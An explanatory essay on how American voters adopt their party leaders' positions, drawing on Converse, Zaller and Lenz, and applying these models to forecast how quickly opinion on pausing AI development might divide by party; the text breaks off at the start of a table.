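# How voters adopt their party leaders' positions, and how fast worry about AI would divide by party

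## Party cues, sorting and how a party divide is measured

If Republican and Democratic leaders took opposite sides on pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI), how soon would American voters divide over AI, and by how much? An AI pause here means halting the development of more capable systems for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A slowdown is a weaker demand. In late 2026, majorities of both parties' supporters think AI is developing too fast, while President Donald Trump has pushed back against slowing it (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

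Political scientists have seen voters divide this way on other issues and have terms to describe it. Party elites are the politicians, officials and prominent commentators voters identify with a party. A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand on an issue, which voters use to form their own views. Cue-taking means adopting a position because one's own party's leaders hold it, or rejecting it because the other party's leaders do.

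### Why voters use party cues

Most people know little about most policies. The classic evidence comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse used a panel survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side both times, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse guessed that the figure for members of Congress would be about eighteen in twenty.

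Converse argued that the only plausible pattern that fitted the answers was a mixture of a hard core with fixed opinions and a remainder whose answers varied at random. If people had been changing their minds, their second answers should have been a better guide to their third than their first answers were, but they were no better. Taken literally, thirteen in twenty landing on the same side implies a hard core of about 30%, since half of the other 70% would do so by chance (30 + 35 = 65).

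Opinions were also loosely connected. People who wanted more government welfare services tended to be more insistent than others on cutting taxes. Party loyalty was far steadier than any view on policy. Converse thought this ironic because a party is, in theory, a means of bringing about policies, and one would expect people to hold on to the end more firmly than the means.

A voter who is steadily loyal to a party but has no settled view of, say, a licensing rule for AI developers can use the party's position as a guide. The position takes seconds to learn, and a voter who has agreed with the party on familiar matters has some reason to expect agreement on an unfamiliar one. Converse distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why, and thought the first spread much more easily. In 1960 the news that the Democratic presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy, was Catholic reached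 almost everybody and affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. Vaguer information about which party served which social class had not reached the least informed voters. "The president is against a pause" is a short message, like the news of Kennedy's religion.

Thirteen in twenty probably understates how much of the public had made up its mind, because vague questions produce unstable answers even from people with firm views. Coppock and Green (2022) also found that even among elites, changing one opinion did not change related ones. They suggest that elites may look consistent partly because others are more likely to criticize them for inconsistency. Even so, voters need a guide, and John Zaller based his model of how leaders' messages turn into opinions on that need.

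### Sorting and polarization

Sorting means that people's party and their position on an issue come to match more closely. Polarization means that opinions move towards opposite extremes. Sorting on a single question is usually measured by the party gap, which is the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who hold it, in percentage points.

In an imaginary electorate, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans say whether they support an AI pause, yes or no, both before and after their leaders take sides.

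| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | All voters in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 | 65 | 65% | 0 points |
| After | 90 | 40 | 65% | 50 points |

A newspaper that printed only the overall figure would report no change, even though most Republicans now oppose a policy that used to have majority support in both parties. Polarization can also happen without sorting. If everybody "somewhat" in favour in both parties became "strongly" in favour, and everybody "somewhat" against became "strongly" against, that would leave nobody in the middle, but the party gap would still be zero.

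Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, argues that the American public has changed mostly by sorting. In one of Fiorina's examples, the average American continued to accept legal abortion in about four of six listed circumstances over some four decades of surveys, while Democrats and Republicans moved apart. Levendusky (2009), in *The Partisan Sort*, attributes such sorting to leaders, who have defined their parties in increasingly polarized terms.

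Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a reply to an earlier statement of Fiorina's view that the public has sorted without polarizing, argues that sorting and polarization have risen together and are parts of the same phenomenon. The dispute matters less than it might seem for forecasting the party gap on an AI pause, because a yes-or-no question measures sorting but not how strongly people feel.

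### Two routes to a wider gap

The figures in the table could have come about in two ways. Perhaps 25 Democrats who opposed a pause came round to it, and 25 Republicans who favoured one turned against it. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind about AI at all: 25 Democrats who opposed a pause became Republicans, and 25 Republicans who favoured one became Democrats. Either way the result is 90 and 40. A single survey gives only the bottom row, and even two surveys of different people give only the two rows. To tell the routes apart, researchers need a panel survey. (Fiorina adds a slower process, in which older voters die and younger ones with better-matched views replace them, but that takes decades.)

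Converse described in general terms how loyal supporters respond when their party switches sides on an issue and they can no longer deny it. They can reconsider either the issue or the party, and they change their view of whichever matters less to their outlook.

Usually it is the issue. In Levendusky's *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009), the test was whether people called themselves liberal or conservative in line with their party. Of those who came into line between 1994 and 1996, 75% changed the label, 9% changed party and 16% changed both. Levendusky also followed partisans who in 1992 disagreed with their party's national leaders on a particular issue, and recorded what they had done by 1994:

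| Issue | Moved view towards party | Moved party loyalty towards view | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government services and spending | 35% | 14% | 5% |
| Defence spending | 30% | 9% | 15% |
| Aid to minorities | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Abortion | 14% | 22% | 30% |

The remaining people either shifted on both counts or moved further out of step with their party. The size of that last group, 29% on government services and spending, is a reason to read the first column with care. If answers fluctuate as much as Converse found, some people who gave an out-of-step answer in 1992 would have given one that matched their party's position in 1994 without prompting from any politician.

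Abortion is an exception to this pattern. Levendusky suspects that constant debate had left nearly everyone knowing where they stood. In 1992, fewer than 1% answered "don't know" on abortion, compared with 15% on services and spending. Busing, the transport of children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration, was a similar case in the 1970s. The Democratic platform supported it in 1972, but 71% of Democrats gave the answer most opposed to it, and most of those who disagreed with the party kept disagreeing. However, prominent Democrats, particularly in the South, also opposed busing, so voters were getting mixed cues from the party.

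In *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, Carsey and Layman (2006) expected people who know that the parties differ on an issue, and who care about it, to adjust their party to fit their view. They expected people who know of the difference but don't much care about the issue to adjust their view to fit their party, and people unaware of the difference to do neither. Panel data from 1992 to 1996 on abortion, government spending and help for African Americans strongly supported these predictions. If AI is a secondary issue for most voters when party leaders split on it, most of the movement should come from people changing their view of a pause.

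### What can distort the party gap

In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The party gap is 22 points, though a figure like this is less certain than it looks.

Chance error is larger for the gap between parties than for a poll's headline percentage. An April poll of 2,596 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had margins of error of 3.8 points for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026). The margin on the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 5.7 points. For a February poll of 1,133 adults, with party margins of 6.1 and 6.4 points (AP-NORC, 2026), it is nearly 9. Between two polls of the larger size, the gap would have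 to change by about 8 points before a reader could call the change real.

Question wording can change the measured party gap by more than sampling error does. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) randomly assigned about 2,260 members of a web panel to be asked whether "global warming" or "climate change" was happening. Among Republicans, 44.0% thought that "global warming" was real and 60.2% thought that "climate change" was. Democrats answered almost the same way to both, at about 87% and 86%. The party gap was therefore 42.9 points with "global warming" and 26.2 with "climate change". The panel did not represent the whole country, so the exact sizes would not carry over, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything except the wording. For the same reason, a poll on an AI "pause" and a later one on a "slowdown"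 can't establish a trend.

A survey question can change its meaning even when its wording stays the same. In 2024, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 74% and 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The gap (Democrats minus Republicans) went from minus 16 points to plus 13. Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and the most likely explanation is that "the government" now meant a different set of people.

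How a poll handles "not sure" answers can affect its results. The same Pew Research Center survey offered that option on whether AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% took it. In the AP-NORC poll, the three substantive answers add up to 99%. Nearly the same share chose "too fast" in both polls (63% in Pew's and 64% in AP-NORC's), but 21% chose one of the other two answers in Pew's and 35% did in AP-NORC's. Analysts can also change the party gap by dropping the unsure. Suppose 60% of Democrats favour a pause, 20% oppose it and 20% are unsure, while 50% of Republicans favour it, 40% oppose it and 10% are unsure. The gap in support is 10 points among everybody and 19 among those with an opinion. Unsure voters who settle on their party's side also widen the gap, without anybody abandoning an earlier view.

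The size of a party gap also depends on who counts as a Democrat or Republican. In Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2026), 29% of adults call themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans. Adding independents who lean towards a party brings the totals to 47% and 43%. Pew includes leaners because their views are much closer to those of the party they lean towards than to those of the opposite leaners. If leaners are less attached to their party, though, including them will tend to shrink the gap. For example, with invented support figures of 80% among declared Democrats and 40% among declared Republicans, and 70% and 50% among their respective leaners, the gap falls from 40 points to about 33.

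These groups also change membership, often for reasons unrelated to the issue in question. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) put Republicans, counting leaners, 4 points ahead in the last quarter of 2024 and Democrats 8 points ahead a year later. Gallup attributes the shift to an unpopular president. Such shifts can change the party gap on AI even if nobody's view of AI changes. In a group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats with the September 2026 views on AI's pace, the gap in the share who think it too fast is 22 points. If five Republicans who think it too fast became Democrats because of grocery prices, the gap would rise to between 25 and 26 points. If the five instead had typical Republican views on AI's pace, the gap would narrow by about a point, because they would lower the Democratic figure.

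### Worry, policy support and priority

Polls on AI measure at least three things. Worry is a belief about how likely or how bad a harm is. Policy support is a judgement about a remedy. Priority is the weight a voter gives the issue against others, such as prices or immigration.

A person can score high on one measure and low on another. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public would rather slow development than stop it. The size of the party gap also varies by question. In the AP-NORC poll that found the 22-point gap on pace, similar shares of both parties said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found a smaller gap in general attitudes, with 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans taking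 a negative view of AI in early 2026.

Policy support would probably sort by party first, because leaders announce positions on policies and a voter can adopt one without revising any belief about the danger. Trump's stated objection to slowing AI is that China would gain an advantage, which a Republican can accept while remaining just as worried about the technology. Worry would probably divide later and less, unless leaders also began to call the danger a hoax or an emergency.

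Priority is the hardest of the three to measure from existing polls. AP-NORC asked how important each of several goals should be to the government, and a respondent could call every one of them very important. The answers therefore don't show what that person would give up for a pause. Carsey and Layman's results suggest that the priority voters give an issue determines whether those who disagree with their party change their view or leave the party.

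Voters may not treat a pause as a separate question. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman conclude that partisans have polarized across whole programmes of policy more than issue by issue, and that the two parties have done so unevenly, with Republicans moving early on race and many Democrats only recently. If leaders presented a pause as one more business regulation, voters could sort along existing lines. The example above has 25 voters move on each side to keep the arithmetic simple, but one party's supporters could easily do most of the moving.

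## Zaller's model of how leaders' messages become opinions

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the best-known account of how politicians' speeches shape voters' answers to pollsters. In Zaller's model, people receive a message, accept or reject it, and store what they accept. When they later answer a survey question, they draw on whichever of the stored ideas come to mind.

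How a person responds to leaders' messages depends on two traits, political awareness and predispositions. Political awareness is how much a person follows and understands politics, and researchers usually measure it with factual questions. Predispositions are stable leanings, such as party loyalty and values, that make a person more willing to accept some messages than others. Zaller calls a reason stored in memory for favouring or opposing something a "consideration". "These systems could escape our control" is a consideration in favour of an AI pause, and "China would overtake us" is one against it.

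### From message to survey answer

Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a university lecture, sets out the four axioms of the model:

- Reception: the more a person engages mentally with an issue, the more likely they are to come across messages about it and understand them.
- Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only so far as they have the information needed to notice the clash.
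- Accessibility: the more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the faster it comes back to mind.
- Response: people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that are in their minds at that moment.

Party cues enter the model through the resistance axiom. The argument that a pause would help China doesn't itself indicate a party. A Democrat who knows that President Trump uses it has a reason to be wary of it, while an equally loyal Democrat who doesn't know this may find it sensible.

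The last two axioms imply that many people have no fixed opinion for a pollster to discover. Zaller's chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* therefore treats attitude change as a shift in the balance of a person's considerations, not a conversion from one settled view to another. If every stored consideration is equally likely to come to mind, a person with F considerations in favour and A against will answer "in favour" with probability F/(F + A).

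An imaginary Republican with eight considerations in favour of a pause and two against would favour it 80% of the time. Accepting three new arguments about China would lower that to 8/13, or about 62%. The same three arguments would move somebody who started with only one consideration, in favour, from 100% to 25%. People who have thought a lot about an issue are therefore harder to move, even when they accept what they hear. Both drops would be larger in the days after a speech, when the new arguments come to mind most easily, and would then partly fade.

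This would explain the unstable answers that Converse found. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, his reassessment of the book twenty years later, Zaller (2012) finds similar instability in a panel survey on government services from 1990 and 1992. Only 54% of people gave the same or a similar answer both times. Vague wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would presumably affect everyone, whereas answers were much less stable among the least informed. Zaller's explanation is that these people hold a jumble of considerations. Someone who wants good schools but hates paying for them may want cuts in April, when income tax is due, and more spending after a news report about teachers losing their jobs.

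### The mathematics of opinion change

For a single message, the model's central equation is:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The second term on the right is the probability that a person accepts the message once they have received it. Suppose a president speaks against an AI pause and nobody important replies. The probabilities below are invented.

| Awareness | Receive the message | President's party: accept | President's party: change | Other party: accept | Other party: change |
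|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

In the president's own party, more aware people change their opinions more, because awareness affects only whether they hear the message. In the other party, people with middling awareness change most, because they follow politics closely enough to hear the message but often don't notice who it comes from. The least aware members of that party would accept the message half the time if they heard it, but four in five never do. Nearly all of the most aware members hear it, and nearly all recognize that it comes from the other side.

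The share who changed is only slightly larger in the middle group than among the least aware, and this difference depends on the numbers used. If 30% of the least aware had received the message instead of 20%, 15% of them would have changed, more than in the middle group.

Zaller models reception and acceptance with logistic functions, S-shaped curves that keep a probability between 0 and 1. A simplified version, with the resistance axiom written in, is:

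Pr(reception) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁W))

Pr(acceptance | reception) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ − b₁D − b₂WD))

W is the person's awareness. D is 0 if the message fits the person's predispositions and 1 if it clashes with them. In the first equation, a₀ is how loud the message is, meaning how much coverage it gets and how hard it is to miss, and a₁ is how much awareness helps a person receive it. In the second, b₀ is how persuasive the message is to people with no reason to resist it, b₁ is the resistance that any clash produces, and b₂ is the extra resistance that comes with awareness.

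The table scores low, middle and high awareness as −1, 0 and 1.6, and uses a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1.4, b₀ = 0.85, b₁ = 1.95 and b₂ = 1.1. For a highly aware member of the other party, the exponent in the acceptance equation, before the outer minus sign, is 0.85 − 1.95 − 1.76 = −2.86, which gives a probability of about 0.05. Equations fitted to real data have more terms. For 2002 opinion on invading Iraq, Zaller used party, ideology and age as sources of resistance.

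Making the message louder, by raising a₀ from 0 to 2, lifts reception to about 0.65, 0.88 and 0.99 for the least, moderately and most aware voters. In the other party, the shares who change their opinion become 0.32, 0.22 and 0.05, so the least aware now move the most. They were always the easiest to persuade, and now more of them hear the argument. Trump's opposition to slowing AI is a simple message, but it may not be a loud one, so its effect depends on how many Republicans have heard it.

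### When leaders agree and when they split

When leaders of both parties back the same policy, Democrats and Republicans each hear their own side endorse it. Neither group has a partisan reason to resist, so the acceptance rate of 0.7 applies to both. Among people in each party who don't already favour the policy, 14% of the least aware, 35% of the middle group and 63% of the most aware come to support it. Support rises with awareness in both parties, and the gap between them stays near zero. Zaller calls this the mainstream pattern.

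If the leaders split, everybody faces two opposing messages. Suppose the messages are equally loud and repeated many times, and people start with no considerations of their own. Among the least aware supporters of the party in favour, each round of messages adds considerations for and against in the ratio 0.14 to 0.10, so 58% of the considerations they store are in favour. The ratio is 0.35 to 0.125 for the middle group, or 74% in favour, and 0.63 to 0.045 for the most aware, or 93%. Among supporters of the party whose leaders are opposed, the shares in favour are 42%, 26% and 7%, from least to most aware. The gap between the parties is therefore less than 20 points among the least aware and more than 80 among the most aware.

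Reception cancels out of these percentages. Among the least aware, the ratio of 0.14 to 0.10 is the same as 0.7 to 0.5, and it would stay the same if they received half or twice as many messages. In the long run, the most aware divide further than the least aware only because of resistance. Reception affects how soon people divide. If the least aware have a 0.2 chance of hearing from their leaders in each round of news coverage, ten rounds will reach about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), roughly the share of the most aware that a single round reaches. In practice it would probably take longer, since somebody who ignored the news last week is likely to ignore it this week too.

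Surveys from the years when the parties disagreed about nearly everything fit the second pattern. In a 2008 survey of registered voters that Zaller analyses, the more Democrats and Republicans knew about politics, the further apart they stood on subjects from health insurance to handguns. Among the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. No obvious principle connects the two positions, but Democratic leaders support both.

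A single survey can't rule out that informed people reason their own way to such combinations. Changes in opinion about the federal budget deficit are better evidence. Michael Tesler, another political scientist, found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem in 2007, when George W. Bush was president. By 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years, the party differences were largest among the best informed. Someone reasoning from fixed principles about public debt would have had no obvious reason to switch sides when the presidency changed hands.

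In the 2008 figures on the Iraq War, by contrast, even poorly informed Democrats and Republicans were far apart. Zaller attributes this to the intensity of the argument over Iraq, which few people could have missed.

### The Vietnam War

The Vietnam War is Zaller's most important case because polls tracked opinion as the issue moved from agreement to division. In August 1964, the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Vietnam, passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and the House with no votes against. Support for the war that year followed the mainstream pattern, rising with awareness. It peaked at about 80% among Republicans, so some informed people remained unpersuaded even when Washington was nearly unanimous.

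Over the next two years prominent liberals began to oppose the war, but supporters of the war still had much the louder voice. The model has an odd implication for liberals during such a period. In this invented illustration, each entry is the number of people who accept a message, out of 100 liberals at each level of awareness:

| Awareness | Accept pro-war message | Accept antiwar message | Balance |
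|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 | 11 towards war |
| Middle | 0.70 × 0.40 = 28 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 | 20 towards war |
| High | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48 | 39 against war |

Moderately aware liberals hear a lot from the president and very little from the president's critics, while the most aware liberals hear both and know which of them are fellow liberals. The opinions of people with the same values should therefore move in opposite directions at the same time.

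Zaller found that between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. He argues that this crossover is stronger evidence for his model than a steady drift apart would have been. If informed liberals and conservatives had separated year by year, each side might have thought the matter through and reached its own conclusion. It is much harder to explain why thinking it through would make moderately informed liberals more hawkish in the same months that it made highly informed ones more dovish. Zaller found similar crossovers in the 1984 Democratic presidential primaries and in elections to Congress.

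In March 1966, 27% of Americans still had no opinion, while 47% were "hawks" and 26% were "doves", according to Gallup.

The crossover links opinion to messages but doesn't prove the messages came from party leaders. University teachers and students held hundreds of teach-ins against the war in the spring of 1965, almost a year before the Democratic senator J. William Fulbright held critical hearings on it. Informed liberals were also the most likely to read journalists' pessimistic reports from Saigon. Surveys taken two years apart can't separate the influence of senators from that of professors and journalists.

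### Tests of the model

Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, disputes the role of reception. If there are 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones about an issue, a person who receives one message in ten will hear far fewer than a person who receives nine in ten, but about two-thirds of what each hears will be liberal. If the mix changes minds, the two people's opinions should move together. The same cancellation occurs in the example of split leaders above.

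Enns tested this by comparing education groups' approval of how presidents handled Vietnam, as well as their opinions on defence spending from 1973 to 1989. The opinions of the most and least informed moved at the same time and in the same direction.

The finding doesn't quite contradict Zaller's. Approving of how Johnson handled the war is not the same as supporting it, since a hawk could also be dissatisfied. Comparing education groups also combines liberals and conservatives, so if the informed members of each camp moved in opposite directions, much of the movement would cancel out. Enns also acknowledges that awareness can affect whether people accept a message. Still, the results suggest that when the news gets worse for everyone, as it did during the Vietnam War, people who barely follow politics notice.

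If reception mostly cancels out, more depends on resistance, which Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested directly in *The RAS Model* (RAS stands for "receive, accept, sample"). They used Canada's 1988 election, which centered on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The governing Conservatives supported the agreement, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Interviewers spoke to about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days, 3,609 in all.

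Reception largely followed Zaller's model, but acceptance did not. Of the most aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third, though this gap did not grow during the campaign. Among people who had received the parties' messages, the more aware were no better at matching their view of the agreement to their predispositions. Among voters inclined against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware, whereas under Zaller's model it should have fallen more for the most aware.

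A possible reply follows from the wording of the resistance axiom, which says that people resist a message only to the extent that they have the information to notice a clash. Everyone in the second part of this test had that cue, because even those who scored low on general awareness knew which party was on which side. On that reading, the result fits Dobrzynska and Blais's suggestion that voters who hear the parties' messages in a hard-fought campaign can connect them to their values. On an issue as prominent as free trade was in Canada, sorting need not be limited to people who follow politics closely.

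Other critics have questioned whether, once researchers correct for random error in survey answers, awareness matters as much as Zaller thought. Paul Goren made this correction and found that poorly informed people connected their values to policies about as well as well-informed people did. Zaller objects that the correction removes too much. If people answer inconsistently because they are ambivalent, then treating all inconsistency as a fault of the questionnaire removes the ambivalence that his model describes. When Zaller applied the same correction to everybody in two of Goren's tests, the link between values and policy views was about 60% stronger in the best-informed third than in the worst-informed third.

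Zaller conceded part of the point. Political knowledge strengthens the link between closely related ideas, such as individualism and opposition to food stamps, much less than the link between unrelated ones. In a 1990 survey, the link between people's economic views and their views on traditional morality was about ten times as strong among the best informed as among the least informed. An AI pause doesn't obviously fit with either party's existing causes, so it probably belongs with the unrelated ideas, which voters need someone to connect for them.

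A more awkward problem is that the model can fit almost any result. In late 2002 some highly informed Republicans opposed invading Iraq, although a Republican president and nearly all Republicans in Congress supported it. Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus thought this damaged the model, and suggested that these people had absorbed news reports casting doubt on the case for war. Zaller replied that the equations can account for this opposition "rather easily" once they include other sources of resistance, such as age, gender and attitudes towards immigrants. But he admitted that because the model can match so many patterns in a single survey, it does not really explain any of them. Dobrzynska and Blais similarly complain that because nobody has precisely defined a message's intensity or familiarity, a researcher can choose a description after seeing the results. Much of the case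 for the model therefore rests on data in which messages changed over time, as they did about the Vietnam War.

### Whether leaders lead or anticipate

Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) examined whether people's support for wars depends more on events, above all casualties, or on how their party's leaders interpret those events. Polls from the Second World War to Iraq largely supported the second explanation. Zaller calls this the most important study of opinion and war in twenty years, and writes that the opposite result would have been a major blow to his own 1992 book.

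Yet Zaller came to think that such studies, including that book, may overstate what leaders can do. Researchers can measure only the cues that politicians give. If politicians speak up when they expect voters to follow and keep quiet when they don't, researchers will mostly observe successes, because politicians will have avoided giving the cues they expected voters to reject.

Johnson chose his message on Vietnam partly because of what voters already felt about communism. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy told a friendly journalist, "We don't have a prayer of staying in Vietnam," but he also said that giving it up to the communists would make re-election impossible. According to Zaller, Kennedy and Johnson both doubted that the war could succeed, but they believed that Republicans would punish them for leaving and that voters would support the Republicans. A Democratic president could have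 tried to persuade the country to accept the loss. Johnson instead gave speeches that persuaded people to back the war, as the model describes.

The political scientist V. O. Key called such feelings latent opinion, meaning what voters will think later, typically at the next election, once a policy has had its effects and the opposition has attacked it. Polls can predict it poorly. In 1988 only 18% of Americans were willing to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia from an attack by Iran. Two years later, after Iraq had invaded neighbouring Kuwait, more than 75% favoured sending them.

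In the October 2002 vote on Iraq, some politicians acted on their sense of latent opinion, against the polls. In September, 79% of the public favoured an invasion if other countries took part, but only 38% if the United States had to go alone. The leading Democratic senators held a similar position and wanted to wait for the United Nations. But several of them, including John Kerry and Joe Biden, voted to let President Bush act without it. More than a dozen Democrats told the *Washington Post* anonymously that colleagues who opposed Bush's strategy would support it for fear of a backlash from voters. Still, 61% of House Democrats and 42% of Democratic senators voted no. The Democrats who switched may have misjudged the public, and Zaller accepts that judging latent opinion from history can go wrong, just as polls can.

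This matters for any forecast about AI, because past cases over-represent positions that voters were ready to accept. Republicans may be less ready to accept Trump's opposition to slowing AI, given how many of them think it is developing too fast. Alternatively, Trump may be betting, as Republicans did in 2002, that an argument about a foreign rival will outweigh majority opinion in the polls. Democrats who want a slowdown could worry, as Democrats did in 2002, that opponents will call them weak.

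In his reassessment, Zaller keeps the receive-accept-sample model but gives up much of the argument around it. His 1992 book included a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where experts of different ideologies debate the evidence and politicians pass their conclusions on to the public. Zaller now thinks that interest groups and activists matter more. They win influence over a party's nominations, the party adopts their cause, and its other supporters then follow the party's lead. On abortion, feminists did this in the Democratic Party and religious conservatives did it in the Republican Party, though neither party had at first shared their aims.

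Zaller also reinterpreted some of the strongest evidence. In 1971 President Richard Nixon announced wage and price controls on television, though they went against Republican principles. In a survey of Republican activists under way at the time, support for price controls was 37% before the speech and 82% after it. In 1992 Zaller had cited these figures as proof of the power of leaders. Twenty years later he thought they showed how weakly even activists had held their view of price controls, compared with their attachment to Nixon. Opinions that people adopt this easily may also have little effect on how they vote. Gabriel Lenz found that voters who had adopted their party's position during a campaign gave it little weight when they chose a candidate.

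## Lenz's test of whether voters follow leaders or choose them

Voters may agree with their party's leaders on an issue for three reasons. The voters may have adopted the leaders' position, they may have chosen leaders who already agreed with them, or the leaders may have taken up a position that was already popular in the party to court their supporters. A president's opposition alone can turn supporters against an AI pause only if voters adopt their leaders' positions.

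Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) set out to test whether voters adopt leaders' positions or choose leaders who already share theirs. Zaller ranks the book with Berinsky's as the most persuasive evidence that leaders influence opinion. Lenz illustrates the problem with the 1948 US presidential election. Democratic president Harry Truman opposed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted union organizing, and his Republican opponent Thomas Dewey supported it. In a survey that October, about 60% of people who thought unions were doing a fine job planned to vote for Truman, compared with less than 30% of those who thought the country would be better off without unions. Truman won by 49.6% to 45.1%, though almost everybody had expected him to lose. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues, who ran the survey, concluded that the campaign had drawn voters' attention back to the economic concerns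 that had built the Democratic majority in the 1930s.

People may instead have preferred Truman because the economy was growing strongly and then adopted his view of unions, while Dewey's supporters adopted Dewey's. Lenz calls the two explanations observationally equivalent because a single survey would look the same whichever was true.

### Measuring views before an issue becomes prominent

Lenz solves this problem by using panel surveys whose first interviews took place before the issue became prominent. Imagine 200 voters in 1948, half of whom support unions and half of whom criticize them. In June, each half splits evenly between Truman and Dewey. By October, 40 people have changed either their candidate or their view of unions. If voters choose leaders, 20 union supporters have switched from Dewey to Truman and 20 critics have switched from Truman to Dewey. If voters follow leaders,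 nobody has changed candidate, but 20 of Truman's voters have gone from criticizing unions to supporting them, and 20 of Dewey's have done the reverse.

| | If voters choose | If voters follow |
|---|---|---|
| October union supporters who back Truman in October | 70% | 70% |
| June union supporters who back Truman in October | 70% | 50% |
| June Truman voters who support unions in October | 50% | 70% |

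A pollster who interviewed people only in October would have only the top row. Lenz also has the June interviews, so he can group people by the view they held before the campaign and check whether their votes moved towards it. He can also group them by their original vote and check whether their views moved.

Lenz argued that researchers had often misread campaigns in which the link between an issue and the vote grew stronger. They attributed the change to priming, in which news coverage and advertising make people give an issue more weight when they judge politicians. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reanalysed four supposed examples with panel data and found little evidence of priming. The coverage had informed some people about where the parties or candidates stood, and many of them had then adopted the position of the side they already preferred.

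Lenz pays special attention to "learners", the people who didn't know the parties' positions at the first interview but did at a later one. Someone who doesn't know which candidate supports unions can't vote on that basis or copy the candidate's view. Someone who has known for years has probably made any change to their vote or their view before the first interview. Learners should make any such change between interviews, so Lenz can observe it in the panel data.

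However, the people counted as learners can include some who only guessed. Someone who knows nothing and guesses both times on a question with two possible answers has a one in four chance of being wrong and then right, which looks like learning, and the same chance of being right twice. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a press release about the book from the University of California, Berkeley, the share of people who correctly identified the parties' policies in two interviews never reached 50%. Even that may overstate how many people knew. If 45% were right both times and everyone who didn't know had guessed, only about 27% would really have known. Many people say "don't know" instead of guessing, so the true figure would be between the two.

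### What happened when issues became prominent

In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, proposed letting workers invest part of their contributions to Social Security, the US state pension, in private accounts. Al Gore, the Democrat, opposed the plan. It became one of the main subjects of the campaign, and voters' opinions of it came to match their choice of candidate more closely. If the priming account were right, Bush would have gained votes from people who already liked investment accounts and lost votes from people who already disliked them. Lenz found that the learners mostly changed their opinions of the accounts rather than their votes. Bush's supporters came to like the accounts more once they knew Bush was in favour, and Gore's supporters came to like them less.

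The Netherlands offers a harsher test, because a disaster rather than a politician made the issue prominent there. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, less than four weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election. The governing Christian Democrats and Liberals had been planning new nuclear power stations, which the Labour Party opposed. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had a strong reason to choose a party by its policy that May. Yet the two governing parties together won 81 of the 150 seats, the same number as at the previous election.

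Seat totals can hide voters moving in both directions, so the panel interviews are needed here too. The case, which Lenz covers in a chapter titled "Avoiding Political Meltdowns", fits his general conclusion that people rarely move to the politician who agrees with them, even when an issue has just become highly prominent and they know where the politicians stand on it. But the Dutch government also postponed its decision on the new power stations after the accident. This gave voters who disliked nuclear power less reason to leave the governing parties, so the result may partly reflect politicians giving way to the public.

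Lenz ran the same kind of test on overall ideology. In an article for YouGov, a polling company, he reported that conservatives who learned during a campaign which candidate was more conservative became no more likely to vote for that candidate and no more approving of them. He found the same for many separate policy issues and in other elections.

Lenz also looked for signs of following in a single survey, which he commissioned from YouGov during the 2012 contest between President Barack Obama and the Republican Mitt Romney. About 60% of respondents knew that Obama and the Democrats were more in favour of abortion rights than Romney and the Republicans. Among those who knew, opinions on abortion predicted opinions on matters that have nothing to do with it:

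| | Abortion should always be legal | Abortion should never be legal |
|---|---|---|
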